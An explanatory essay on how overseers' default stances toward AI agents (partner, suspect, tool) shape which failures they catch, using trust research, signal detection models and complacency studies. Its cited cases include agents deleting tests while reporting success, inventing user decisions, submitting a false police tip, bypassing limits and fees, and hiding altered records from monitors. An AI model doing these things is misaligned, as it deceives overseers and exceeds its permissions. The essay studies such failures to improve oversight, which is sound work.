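# Partner or suspect: default stances in human oversight of AI agents

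## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as a partner or as a suspect?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts through tools, files or accounts. The overseer, the person responsible for what the agent does, usually starts with an assumption about it before seeing evidence from the case at hand. Overseers who treat the agent as a partner assume that it shares their aim and sometimes makes mistakes, while those who treat it as a suspect assume that it may be working against them and may hide this. It is an open question whether these two default stances lead people to catch different failures. Psychologists who study automation, management researchers, philosophers of trust and AI safety researchers have each worked on part of it, mostly while studying other questions.

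### Agents and overseers

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s and find it among today's leading companies too. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that in an agent, a language model directs its own process and use of tools. For oversight, the key feature of an agent is that it acts. A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it, whereas an agent with an email account may have written to six people before anyone checks.

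Suppose a company's AI agent drafts next year's budget for one department. The agent opens last year's ledger, emails the team leads to ask for their hiring plans, fills in a spreadsheet and writes a short memo explaining the figures. The manager who must approve the budget notices that the line for outside contractors is $40,000 lower than she expected.

An agent's error may have a mundane cause. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as coworkers inside an organisation, some agents produced wrong figures because a formula summed a fixed range of spreadsheet rows and missed rows that colleagues added later. Agents also passed on guesses as confirmed facts, and in 198 failed checks an agent misjudged the scope of a hold or an instruction.

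The manager's role here is oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening. In practice, an overseer may approve single actions before the agent takes them, watch a run as it happens, review the finished work, or audit the system over many runs. The budget manager mostly reviews finished work. The paper adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it, and warns that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible but unable to prevent harm.

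### Partner, suspect and tool

Many people take a third stance, treating an agent as an instrument, much like a spreadsheet, and holding its user responsible for every result. The three stances differ in what people assume about the agent's aim, and their other differences follow from that.

| | Partner stance | Suspect stance | Tool stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's aim | The same as the overseer's | Possibly opposed to the overseer's, and possibly hidden | None of its own; it is an instrument |
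| Why the contractor line is low | A slip or a misunderstanding | Perhaps a slip, perhaps an omission made to look like one | A bad input, or a defect the user should have caught |
| Who owns the mistake | The agent as author, with the manager as its supervisor | The agent, if it meant the omission; the overseer, for safeguards that let it through | The user |

A manager who treats the agent as a partner will probably ask it where the figure came from and treat the answer as help. If she takes the suspect stance, she checks the ledger instead, because the answer would come from the same source she doubts. If she sees the agent as a tool, there is nobody to ask, and she checks the formula as she would check her own. To take the suspect stance, she only has to think the agent may have hidden the contractors; she doesn't have to conclude that it did.

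The tool stance matters for reading the evidence because some of the most relevant experiments compare "colleague" with "tool" and leave out "suspect". In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources identical documents with errors built in, changing only the stated author. The finance managers reviewed budgets, much as in the example above. The trial registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists three stated authors: an AI tool, a human employee whom the participant supervised, and "ALEX-3, an AI employee" in the same position. None of these descriptions gave managers any reason to think that the author wanted to deceive them. A difference between the tool and AI employee groups therefore shows what happens when authorship seems to move from the reviewer to someone else, but it doesn't measure the effect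 of suspicion.

Wiles explained the shift in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. A person who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but a person who has started calling the spreadsheet Steve may think Steve made it. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager whose organisation had named an agent Kevin reported that colleagues responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made a mistake.

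Formal responsibility does not necessarily shift when the feeling of responsibility does. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an accountability wedge. People may blame the AI employee, but nobody can discipline it, so enforceable responsibility stays with humans. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes a related problem, in which workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has passed to an AI system. If the contractor line is wrong, the finance director will call the manager, whether she treated the agent as a partner or as a suspect.

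### Several kinds of partner

"Partner" also covers relationships that call for very different amounts of checking. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, the consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) report that people treat an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. Their article is a commentary and gives no sample size, so it is better evidence that these five approaches exist than of how common each one is.

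All of these except the tool are versions of the partner stance, and they differ in how much competence and independence the manager expects. If she treats the budget agent as an intern, she explains the department to it, inspects each line and hands over more work as it improves, but she may waste time on things it already does reliably. If she treats it as a service provider, she sets the deliverables and the points at which it must come back to her, and may lose sight of what happens in between. A teammate works with her throughout, and she may wrongly assume that it knows what everyone in the department knows. She consults an expert for analysis she could not do herself, which makes her less likely to question the result.

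A partner stance does not determine how closely someone checks an agent's work. The manager with an intern may read the budget more closely than a mildly suspicious manager in a hurry. The people Ferrazzi and Smith describe worry about agents that are wrong or not capable enough for the task, but none of the five models is a suspect that might be working against its overseer.

### Trust, reliance and suspicion

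Everyday language would call the partner stance trust and the suspect stance distrust. That is roughly right, but the research literature draws finer lines.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as the attitude of expecting an agent, human or automated, to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match the person's trust. A manager with ten minutes left may sign an agent's budget even though she distrusts it. Another may trust the agent but redo the sums because company policy requires it. An experiment that records only who signed therefore measures reliance rather than trust.

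Lee and See also distinguish three grounds on which people trust automation. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended. Two managers can agree about performance, both expecting the agent to get 99 sums in 100 right, and still take opposite stances because they disagree about purpose. This category fits AI agents imperfectly, because Lee and See had the designers' intent in mind and an agent could have aims that its designers never intended.

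The philosopher Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, whereas mere reliance can rest on habit or fear. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Baier's example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food is more useful for understanding the suspect stance. Customers may have to go on buying there, and they can count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. An overseer with a suspect stance can likewise use an agent every day, provided that something other than the agent's good will, such as a ledger it cannot edit, protects her from harm.

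The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the philosopher Richard Holton's view that trusting someone involves a "participant stance", in which we treat them as a person responsible for their actions and not simply as an object. The partner and suspect stances both lean this way because, unlike the tool stance, they credit the agent with aims. The tool stance is therefore a poor midpoint between the other two, and a study that moves people from "tool" to "colleague" has not moved them halfway from suspicion to trust. A stance is how the overseer regards the agent, which is a separate matter from whether the agent can bear anyone good or ill will. Most philosophers model trust on relations between people, so their distinctions need some care when applied to software.

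Treating an AI agent as a partner is compatible with a great deal of checking, so one of those distinctions does not transfer well. According to the encyclopedia, the more a person monitors and constrains somebody, perhaps past a certain threshold, the less they trust them. But a well-meaning colleague can be careless, and a manager can recheck every line of their work without doubting their motives.

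Suspicion is more than a low level of trust. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviews work in psychology, communication, management and other fields. It defines suspicion as simultaneous uncertainty, extra mental effort, such as thinking up other explanations for a discrepancy, and a perception of possible malicious intent. According to the review, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. A person can also feel neither trust nor suspicion, as is probably true of the manager when she first meets the budget agent.

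*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a US Air Force report, adds that suspicious users suspend judgment while they gather information. Its questionnaire uses everyday scenes, such as a customer receiving less change than expected. The trusting answer is to believe that the amount is correct and not count it. Thinking of reasons for a mistake and wondering whether the cashier did it on purpose both count towards suspicion, but being *certain* that all cashiers cheat is scored as paranoia. An overseer who is sure that her agent is hostile has likewise lost the uncertainty that Bobko and colleagues consider essential to suspicion, and she has little reason left to look for other explanations.

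This research measures something slightly different from the suspect stance. Bobko and colleagues define suspicion as a passing state of mind, which an odd figure might trigger, while a default stance exists before the figure appears. The questionnaire comes closer because it measures a lasting trait, but that trait is a readiness to be suspicious across everyday situations, not an assumption about an AI agent. When the suspicion concerns technology, the malicious party in this research is whoever is behind it, such as a developer, an employer or a hacker. The suspect stance also includes the possibility that the agent has aims of its own.

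### What a stance is easily confused with

An agent's permissions are the most visible sign of how it is treated, but they don't establish whether it is treated as a partner or a suspect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role. At the collaborator level, user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and the user can take over at any point. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. These grades describe what an agent may do without asking, and either stance can accompany either grade. The budget agent may have read-only access to the ledger because the manager fears tampering, or because drafting a budget doesn't require changing the ledger.

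A stance also differs from a considered belief. Banks count their tellers' cash without believing that any particular teller is a thief. Holton similarly argues that relying on something means planning on its happening, which a person can do despite having doubts. The manager might put the chance of deliberate deception at one in ten thousand and still arrange her review as if it could happen, because the damage would be severe. Evidence that deception is rare would not be enough to change her approach, because she would also need to know the drawbacks of her precautions.

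Trust built on a record is different again, because it should change as the record grows. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. They also report, from research on trust between people, that a general predisposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as a relationship develops. A default stance works in much the same way, so it should affect how a person reviews an agent's first budget more than its twentieth. However, the suspect stance may fade more slowly than the partner stance. Nineteen clean budgets are good evidence that the agent can draft a budget, but an agent waiting for a bigger opportunity to misbehave would also have produced them.

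### Reviewers, systems and research programmes

So far we have treated the stance as an individual's. *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (Bobko, 2014) proposes studying suspicion in groups and organisations as well as in individuals, and default stances should be studied the same way.

A company can build a stance into its procedures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the architecture of oversight, meaning its parts and how they fit together, from the process of monitoring and intervening within it. They also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many tasks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Suppose the company keeps a log that the agent cannot alter and has a second person compare every budget with the ledger. The company is then treating the agent as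 a possible suspect, even if the manager who works with it thinks of it as a pleasant colleague. Another manager may be wary of the agent but have only ten minutes per budget and no access to the ledger, so she can check little of its work.

Research programmes also take stances through their planning assumptions. Alignment research tries to make an AI system's aims match what its overseers intend, while control research designs safeguards meant to hold even if that effort has failed, and so plans as if the AI were a suspect. The researchers themselves may not feel that suspicion in their daily work. Someone who designs defences against a hostile agent may use another agent to write the code and barely glance at the result.

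Evidence from one of these settings may not apply to another. The managers whom Wiles and colleagues studied had 20 minutes and five documents each, so the study is evidence about the attention of individual reviewers. It does not show whether a company should add a second reviewer, and it has even less bearing on whether a laboratory should plan for a deceptive model. An automatic comparison with the ledger might have caught the missing $40,000 however trusting the manager was.

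## How could a stance change which failures an overseer notices?

The contractor line in the budget example is $40,000 too low, and at least five causes could produce that figure. Each leaves a different trace, so a manager who looks in only one place will find some causes and miss others.

| Kind of failure | What happened to the $40,000 | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A formula misses two contractors whom a colleague added later | The total disagrees with the rows above it |
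| Misread instruction | The manager asked for "committed spending", so the agent left out contractors who had not signed yet | The sums are right, but they cover less than the manager meant |
| Corner-cutting reported as success | One team lead never replied, the agent entered a zero, and its memo states that every lead confirmed | The memo claims a reply that is not in the mailbox |
| Manipulation by a third party | A supplier's website shows a price without its compulsory fees, and the agent copies it | The budget matches its source, but the source is misleading |
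| Deliberate concealed harm | The agent lowers the figure for a purpose of its own and changes its notes to match | Perhaps nothing in the files it can edit; a mismatch with records it cannot reach |

The usefulness of the agent's own account differs from row to row. An agent that made a formula error can probably find it when the manager asks. If the agent misread the instruction, its account is accurate, and anyone who reads it closely will see the misunderstanding. An agent that cut a corner has already given a false account, and one that a supplier misled will give a sincere account that is wrong. An agent that is concealing harm uses its account to help conceal it.

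### Failures in real use

The most reliable figures from real use concern corner-cutting. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 sessions between people and coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Zhang's own lab, Transluce. Zhang looked for two behaviours, overselling and evading monitoring. An agent oversells when its messages would leave a reasonable user with a better impression of the work than the transcript supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a review or test of its own work without the user's permission. A language model judged every transcript against a written rubric, rating a case severe if the behaviour was blatant or its consequences were serious. Another model then argued the opposite side of each severe case.

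The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. The 1.9% is therefore an unreliable estimate of the rate other users should expect.

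An agent assigned to update a set of software tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The code compiled and passed its automatic style checks. At least for a user who read only the summary, this was a silent defect, meaning a fault that the visible checks don't reveal. The agent did mention the missing test in its recorded reasoning.

Another agent was supposed to interview its user about a product's design, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, wrote them into a file as settled decisions and presented a summary of about a dozen. This came to light because the user asked why there had been no questions. A manager who treats agents as partners might call this a tool failure, while one who treats them as suspects might call it forgery. Overseers using Zhang's rubric don't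 have to choose, because the test is whether the agent's claim would mislead a reasonable user when an accurate one was easily available. They can often judge that without knowing the agent's motive.

Zhang's percentages don't show how corner-cutting compares with honest error, because the rubric excluded incompetence from severity ratings. The judge probably also missed some omissions, which are harder to find than false statements because finding them requires reading the whole transcript. Zhang did not record what users assumed about their agents, so the study can't show which users would notice the failures it describes.

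A misread instruction can look much worse to an observer than it would if the task were a budget. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts recent incidents with its Claude models into four categories: running commands on outside servers, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

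In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, one of those pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

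Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ), so most of the delay was in detection. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had known nothing about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label prevented harm to the investigation, but it probably also kept the incident quiet, because no detective had a reason to ask who had written the tip. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

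Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but added that further analysis might change its view. The police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both can be right, since Anthropic was describing the likely cause and the police were concerned with what the tip would have meant to a detective who read it.

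Most of the other incidents were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. These fit the five kinds less neatly. An agent that works around a limit and reports it has misjudged how far its instructions reach, whereas one that leaves the workaround out of its report has cut a corner. Bot Mutiny describes one incident in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. A reviewer who inspected only the finished analysis might have found nothing wrong, because the failure was in how the agent obtained the data.

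### When someone else misleads the agent

Manipulation by a third party differs from other kinds of failure because the agent may be loyal and competent by ordinary standards and still produce a bad result. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The tasks covered 16 types of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked in the seller's favour. The researchers scored whether an agent's written reasoning referred to the manipulation (awareness) separately from whether its actions escaped it (avoidance).

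The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. Even when they recognised it, they tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. In one example, an agent subscribing to a content creator accepted personalised advertising without checking with the user, because a confusing question made consent look necessary.

Tang and colleagues then compared the best-performing agent with people doing the same tasks alone, and with people who watched the agent and could take over at any point. People failed because they fell back on mental shortcuts and habits of compliance, while the agent failed because of blind spots in how it followed procedures. Supervision helped the pairs avoid the designs, though they still fell for some. It also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load. The agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so the findings about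 human supervisors will probably hold up longer than those about agents. The study did not vary what the supervisors assumed about the agent.

The budget manager's usual checks will confirm the wrong figure. If she asks the agent, it will point to the supplier's website, and the figure there will match the budget. She needs something independent of both the agent and the website, such as last year's invoices.

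### Harm that an agent hides

Evidence that agents deliberately cause harm and hide it comes mainly from tests. In case studies of models acting on their own motivations against a user's instructions, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The case studies are meant to give developers something specific to measure and guard against, so they don't show how often agents do this in real work.

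Harm and concealment can also occur separately. Anthropic judged that Claude's actions in earlier cybersecurity incidents were misaligned. In a modified replay, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. But Claude never tried to conceal the evidence in those incidents, so an overseer with access to the record could have found them without being especially suspicious. Detection is harder when the agent has also tampered with the record. The shortage of known examples of such tampering is weak reassurance, because successful tampering would go unnoticed.

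### Four routes from a stance to a missed failure

A stance could affect which failures an overseer notices by changing how readily they raise an alarm, how much effort they put in, what evidence they look for, or how they explain something that looks odd.

An overseer's alarm threshold is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she objects. She may dismiss a $5,000 discrepancy as rounding or timing if she assumes that the agent shares her aim, but she may query it if she thinks the agent might be working against her. She sees the same discrepancy in both cases, and only her readiness to act on it differs.

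Effort is the time and attention the manager gives to the review. A partner stance may reduce it, particularly once an agent has a good record, as research on automation complacency describes. A suspect stance should increase it, since Bobko and colleagues define suspicion as partly involving extra mental work. But the manager's time is limited, and if she spends half an hour checking the agent's logs for signs of tampering, she can't use that time to ask whether the department needs six contractors.

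The evidence she looks for depends on what she thinks might be wrong. If she suspects mistakes, she checks the formulas and the agent's explanation, while if she suspects deception, she checks the ledger. She finds the formula error in the first search, and also in the second if the ledger happens to include the missing contractors. She finds the altered notes only when she looks outside the agent's own files. She may miss the problem with the contractors who had not signed yet in both searches, because the formulas work and the ledger contains nothing about them. To find that problem, she has to compare the budget with what she meant to ask for.

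Finally, she has to explain any anomaly she finds, and her explanation determines what she does next. A slip calls for correcting one line, while sabotage would call for reopening every budget the agent has drafted. If she mistakes sabotage for a slip, she stops looking too soon. She may also make the opposite mistake and spend a week investigating motives while the faulty formula stays in the template for next year's budget.

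People can explain the same behaviour in very different ways. In a dispute among Claude's users in November 2026, several claimed that the model was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, proposes a more innocent explanation, in which users mistake an overactive model for a hostile one.

The users' suspicion had a precedent. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Fable 5 safeguards that limited its effectiveness on some AI development work without telling the user, and had backed down after researchers objected. For the later Fable 5.2, the company announced that it had held back certain AI research skills during training. A poor result could therefore come from an overeager model, a known limit on its skills or, as the users feared, something hidden. Confronting the model would not reveal which, because a model's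 apology, in Breunig's words, "isn't evidence of anything".

### A worked model of the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, separates how readily a person raises an alarm from how well they can tell faulty work from sound work. Suppose that the manager reviews 1,000 budget lines in a year and that 20 of them are faulty. Each line gives her some impression of wrongness, which the theory treats as a single score. Sound lines vary, because some look odd for innocent reasons, and their scores form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the faulty lines form another bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. Her sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres:

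*d′* = (mean for faulty work − mean for sound work) / standard deviation

Let *d′* be 2. The curves still overlap, so some sound lines look worse to her than some faulty ones, and no threshold will separate them perfectly. If she objects to every line that scores above a threshold *c*, then

share of faulty lines caught = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

share of sound lines wrongly queried = Φ(−*c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With a threshold of 1.5 she catches Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the faulty lines and queries Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, of the sound ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises those shares to 93% and 31%.

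| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 20 | about 14 | about 19 |
| False alarms, out of 980 sound lines | about 65 | about 302 |
| Alarms that point to a real fault | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 17 |

She judges budgets equally well in both columns. With the lower threshold, she catches nearly five more faults but raises about 237 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra fault. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

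To find the best threshold, take a line with score *x* and let *p* be the share of all lines that are faulty. Objecting wastes effort if the line is sound, and staying silent is costly if it is faulty. At the best threshold the two expected costs are equal:

(1 − *p*) × *f*sound(*x*) × cost of a false alarm = *p* × *f*faulty(*x*) × cost of a miss

Here *f*sound and *f*faulty are the heights of the two curves at *x*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Rearranging gives the optimal threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is for a faulty line than for a sound one:

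*f*faulty(*x*) / *f*sound(*x*) = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The manager should object whenever the ratio on the left is larger than the quantity on the right. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a threshold *c* is *e* raised to the power (*d′c* − *d′*²/2), which is *e* to the power (2*c* − 2) when *d′* is 2. This is 2.718 at a threshold of 1.5 and 0.368 at 0.5. With 980 sound lines and 20 faulty ones, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 49. A threshold of 1.5 is therefore best when a miss is as bad as about 18 false alarms (49/2.718), and a threshold of 0.5 is best when a miss is as bad as about 133 (49/0.368).

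If each false alarm costs $50 of staff time, the higher threshold suits faults that cost about $900 to miss, and the lower one suits faults that cost about $6,700. If every missed fault costs $40,000, the manager should query about two-thirds of the sound lines, so she might as well check every line.

A default stance fits into this formula as a prior belief about *p*. Suppose a miss is as bad as 18 false alarms, but the manager believes that 13% of lines are faulty when the true share is 2%. Using the formula, she then chooses the 0.5 threshold. She catches more faults, but her misses and false alarms add up to the equivalent of about 327 false alarms, compared with about 177 if she had believed the true share. An overly trusting manager makes the opposite mistake when misses are much worse than false alarms.

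The suspect stance is hard to justify on these terms because deliberate deception is rare. The manager in the previous section put its chance at one in ten thousand. Even if deceptive lines looked as odd to her as other faulty lines do, the 0.5 threshold would pay for itself only if missing a deceptive line cost as much as 27,000 false alarms, or about $1.4 million at $50 each. Some harms are that large, but few of them are likely to occur in a departmental budget.

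### Where the overseer looks

So far the stance has changed only the threshold, while sensitivity has stayed at 2 for every kind of fault. The other three routes can change sensitivity.

More effort can raise *d′* for all kinds of faults. If the manager adds a second check that is as informative as the first and independent of it, *d′* rises by a factor of √2, to about 2.83. She can then catch about 18 of the 20 faults with the same 65 false alarms. This gain depends on the checks being independent, so asking the agent whether its memo is accurate adds little.

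An agent that hides a fault well lowers the manager's sensitivity, because the faulty line looks like a sound one. On the evidence the agent controls, *d′* for that fault approaches 0, and her chance of catching it falls to her false-alarm rate. At the 0.5 threshold she would query 31% of the concealed faults and 31% of the sound lines, which is no better than picking lines at random. A suspect stance that only makes her quicker to object is therefore of very little use against such an agent. To be useful, the stance has to make her check different evidence, such as the ledger or the bank statement.

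A simple count of faults could also hide the effect of looking in different places. Suppose ten of the 20 faults are honest errors and ten are concealed. One manager studies the formulas and has a *d′* of 3 for honest errors and 1 for concealed faults. Her colleague studies the logs and has the reverse. With a threshold of 1.5, each catches between 12 and 13 faults and raises about 65 false alarms. But the first manager catches about nine honest errors and three concealed faults, while her colleague catches about three honest errors and nine concealed faults. These figures are invented, and concealment is surely not half of all faults, but in an experiment that reported only the total, two such managers would appear equally good and the difference in what they catch would be missed.

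The model also assumes that the manager never tires. At ten minutes each, 302 false alarms would take her about 50 hours, and she would have to examine the last one as carefully as the first. If she starts dismissing alarms without reading them, her real threshold has risen again, regardless of what she thinks of the agent.

### What each stance should miss

The four routes suggest several hypotheses about human overseers. Zhang, Anthropic, and Tang and colleagues give examples of the failures, but none of them assigned overseers to different stances, so their work cannot confirm any of the hypotheses.

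The main hypothesis about overseers who treat the agent as a partner is that they miss concealment, because they ask the agent about a questionable line, accept an explanation that fits, and correct only that line. The same habit should make them weak at catching corner-cutting, where the failure is a false report. They should do better at catching misread instructions, because a manager who discusses the task with the agent has more chances to discover that they understood "committed spending" differently.

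Overseers who treat an agent as a suspect should be better at catching false reports and altered records, provided that they have independent evidence and the time to use it. One hypothesis about their weakness is that they miss sincere but poor work. An overseer looking for deceit would find very little in the work of an agent with a complete log, accurate notes and a bad forecasting method. Another hypothesis is that they raise too many false alarms, because they lower their threshold for flagging problems without getting better at telling faulty work from sound work. Overseers who miss poor work need to look at more than honesty, whereas those who raise too many false alarms need better evidence or a higher threshold. Experiments on suspicion can help to distinguish these failures if they record false alarms as well as faults caught.

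It is harder to say which stance would help an overseer notice manipulation by a third party, such as a supplier who misleads the agent about a price. An overseer who treats the agent as a partner may trust the price because the agent acted in good faith, while one who treats it as a suspect may watch the agent so closely that they overlook the supplier. A suspicious overseer who checks last year's invoices would catch the problem, but so would a trusting one who knows what contractors usually charge.

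A fair test would plant several kinds of fault in the same work, give overseers who treat the agent as a partner and overseers who treat it as a suspect the same time and records, and count catches separately for each kind of fault. If the suspicious group caught more faults of every kind but also raised more false alarms, a lower threshold for flagging faults could explain the result, and there would be no reason to think the stance had changed where they looked. If each group did better on different kinds of fault, with similar rates of false alarms, the stance probably did change where they looked.

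## Why do people stop checking an agent that usually works?

A check takes the same time whether or not it finds anything. A manager who has spent several working days going through forty budgets line by line and found no errors, while the rest of her work piled up, will probably start to skim. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for monitoring an automated system less because it usually works, as when a manager doesn't open the ledger. A related habit, automation bias, is following the system's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. A manager with this bias might accept the agent's figure even with the ledger open.

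Both problems are much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Engineers had automated these because they thought human operators were unreliable, but still relied on the operators to watch the machine and step in when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are very bad at this job. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop watching controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. A classic way to hold their attention was to make them keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People may likewise click "approve" on an agent's requests without noticing what they are approving.

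Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can compensate for a developing fault, so that nobody notices it until it is out of control. She added that operators who only watch will lose the skills they need to judge what they see. A manager who last drafted a budget three years ago, for example, may no longer remember what contractors usually cost. Bainbridge based these claims on other people's experiments and on experience of industrial plants, and did not test them herself.

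### When checking rarely pays

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose closely checking one budget line costs the manager $10 of her time and catches 70% of silent defects, and each defect she misses costs the department $1,000. If 2% of lines contain a silent defect, the average check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $1,000, or $14, which is more than it costs. If the agent improves until only 1% of lines contain one, the average check saves $7, and she should spend the time on something else. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

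The manager has to estimate the defect rate herself, and her own checks are her main evidence. In a year with 1,000 lines and 20 silent defects, she would find 14 of the defects by checking every line and about three by checking one line in five. If she judges the agent by the number of defects she finds, she will think it has improved when she checks less, and she may then check even less. She could avoid this mistake by dividing the number of defects she found by the number of checks she made, but she would need to keep a record of both.

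An overseer may check an agent very little because it has proved reliable, or because she has stopped collecting the evidence that would show it isn't, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

### The flight simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

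*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described an early version with 24 adults in more detail. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 (87.5%) at the high setting and nine (56.25%) at the low setting, leaving two or seven for the participant. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red warning light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was a pointer that had moved off centre on one of four meters. The participant had ten seconds to respond before the meter reset itself.

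The two groups did about equally well in the first block, with no statistically significant difference. Participants whose routine kept changing did better in every later block. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80% of the failures, while those with a steady routine continued to catch few. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady-routine group improved but did not catch up. In the 1993 experiment, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

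Surprisingly, people neglected a steady routine about as much when it missed almost half of all malfunctions as when it missed an eighth, and the difference was not significant. The researchers had predicted that steadiness would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop revising it. But with only 24 people spread over four arrangements, the study could easily have missed a real effect of reliability.

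The experiments also help explain why people miss the failures. When monitoring was the only task, participants in the 1993 study caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so they could evidently see the pointer move. With two other tasks on the screen, they were probably looking elsewhere. This was partly because participants were following instructions, since the experimenters in the earlier version had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel. But the experimenters had also warned participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, and this warning did not keep them watching.

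Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system failed to flag and to act on its wrong recommendations. It also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. A company that responds to a missed fault by reminding its managers to stay alert should therefore not expect much improvement.

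### When faults are rare

Failures in the simulator were frequent by the standards of office work. Even at the high setting, participants in the early version faced one every five minutes on average. A manager whose agent makes one serious mistake a year has a harder job, and she may miss the mistake even if she gives the job her full attention.

Evidence for this comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among distracting objects. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The problem gets worse with even rarer targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal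 items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

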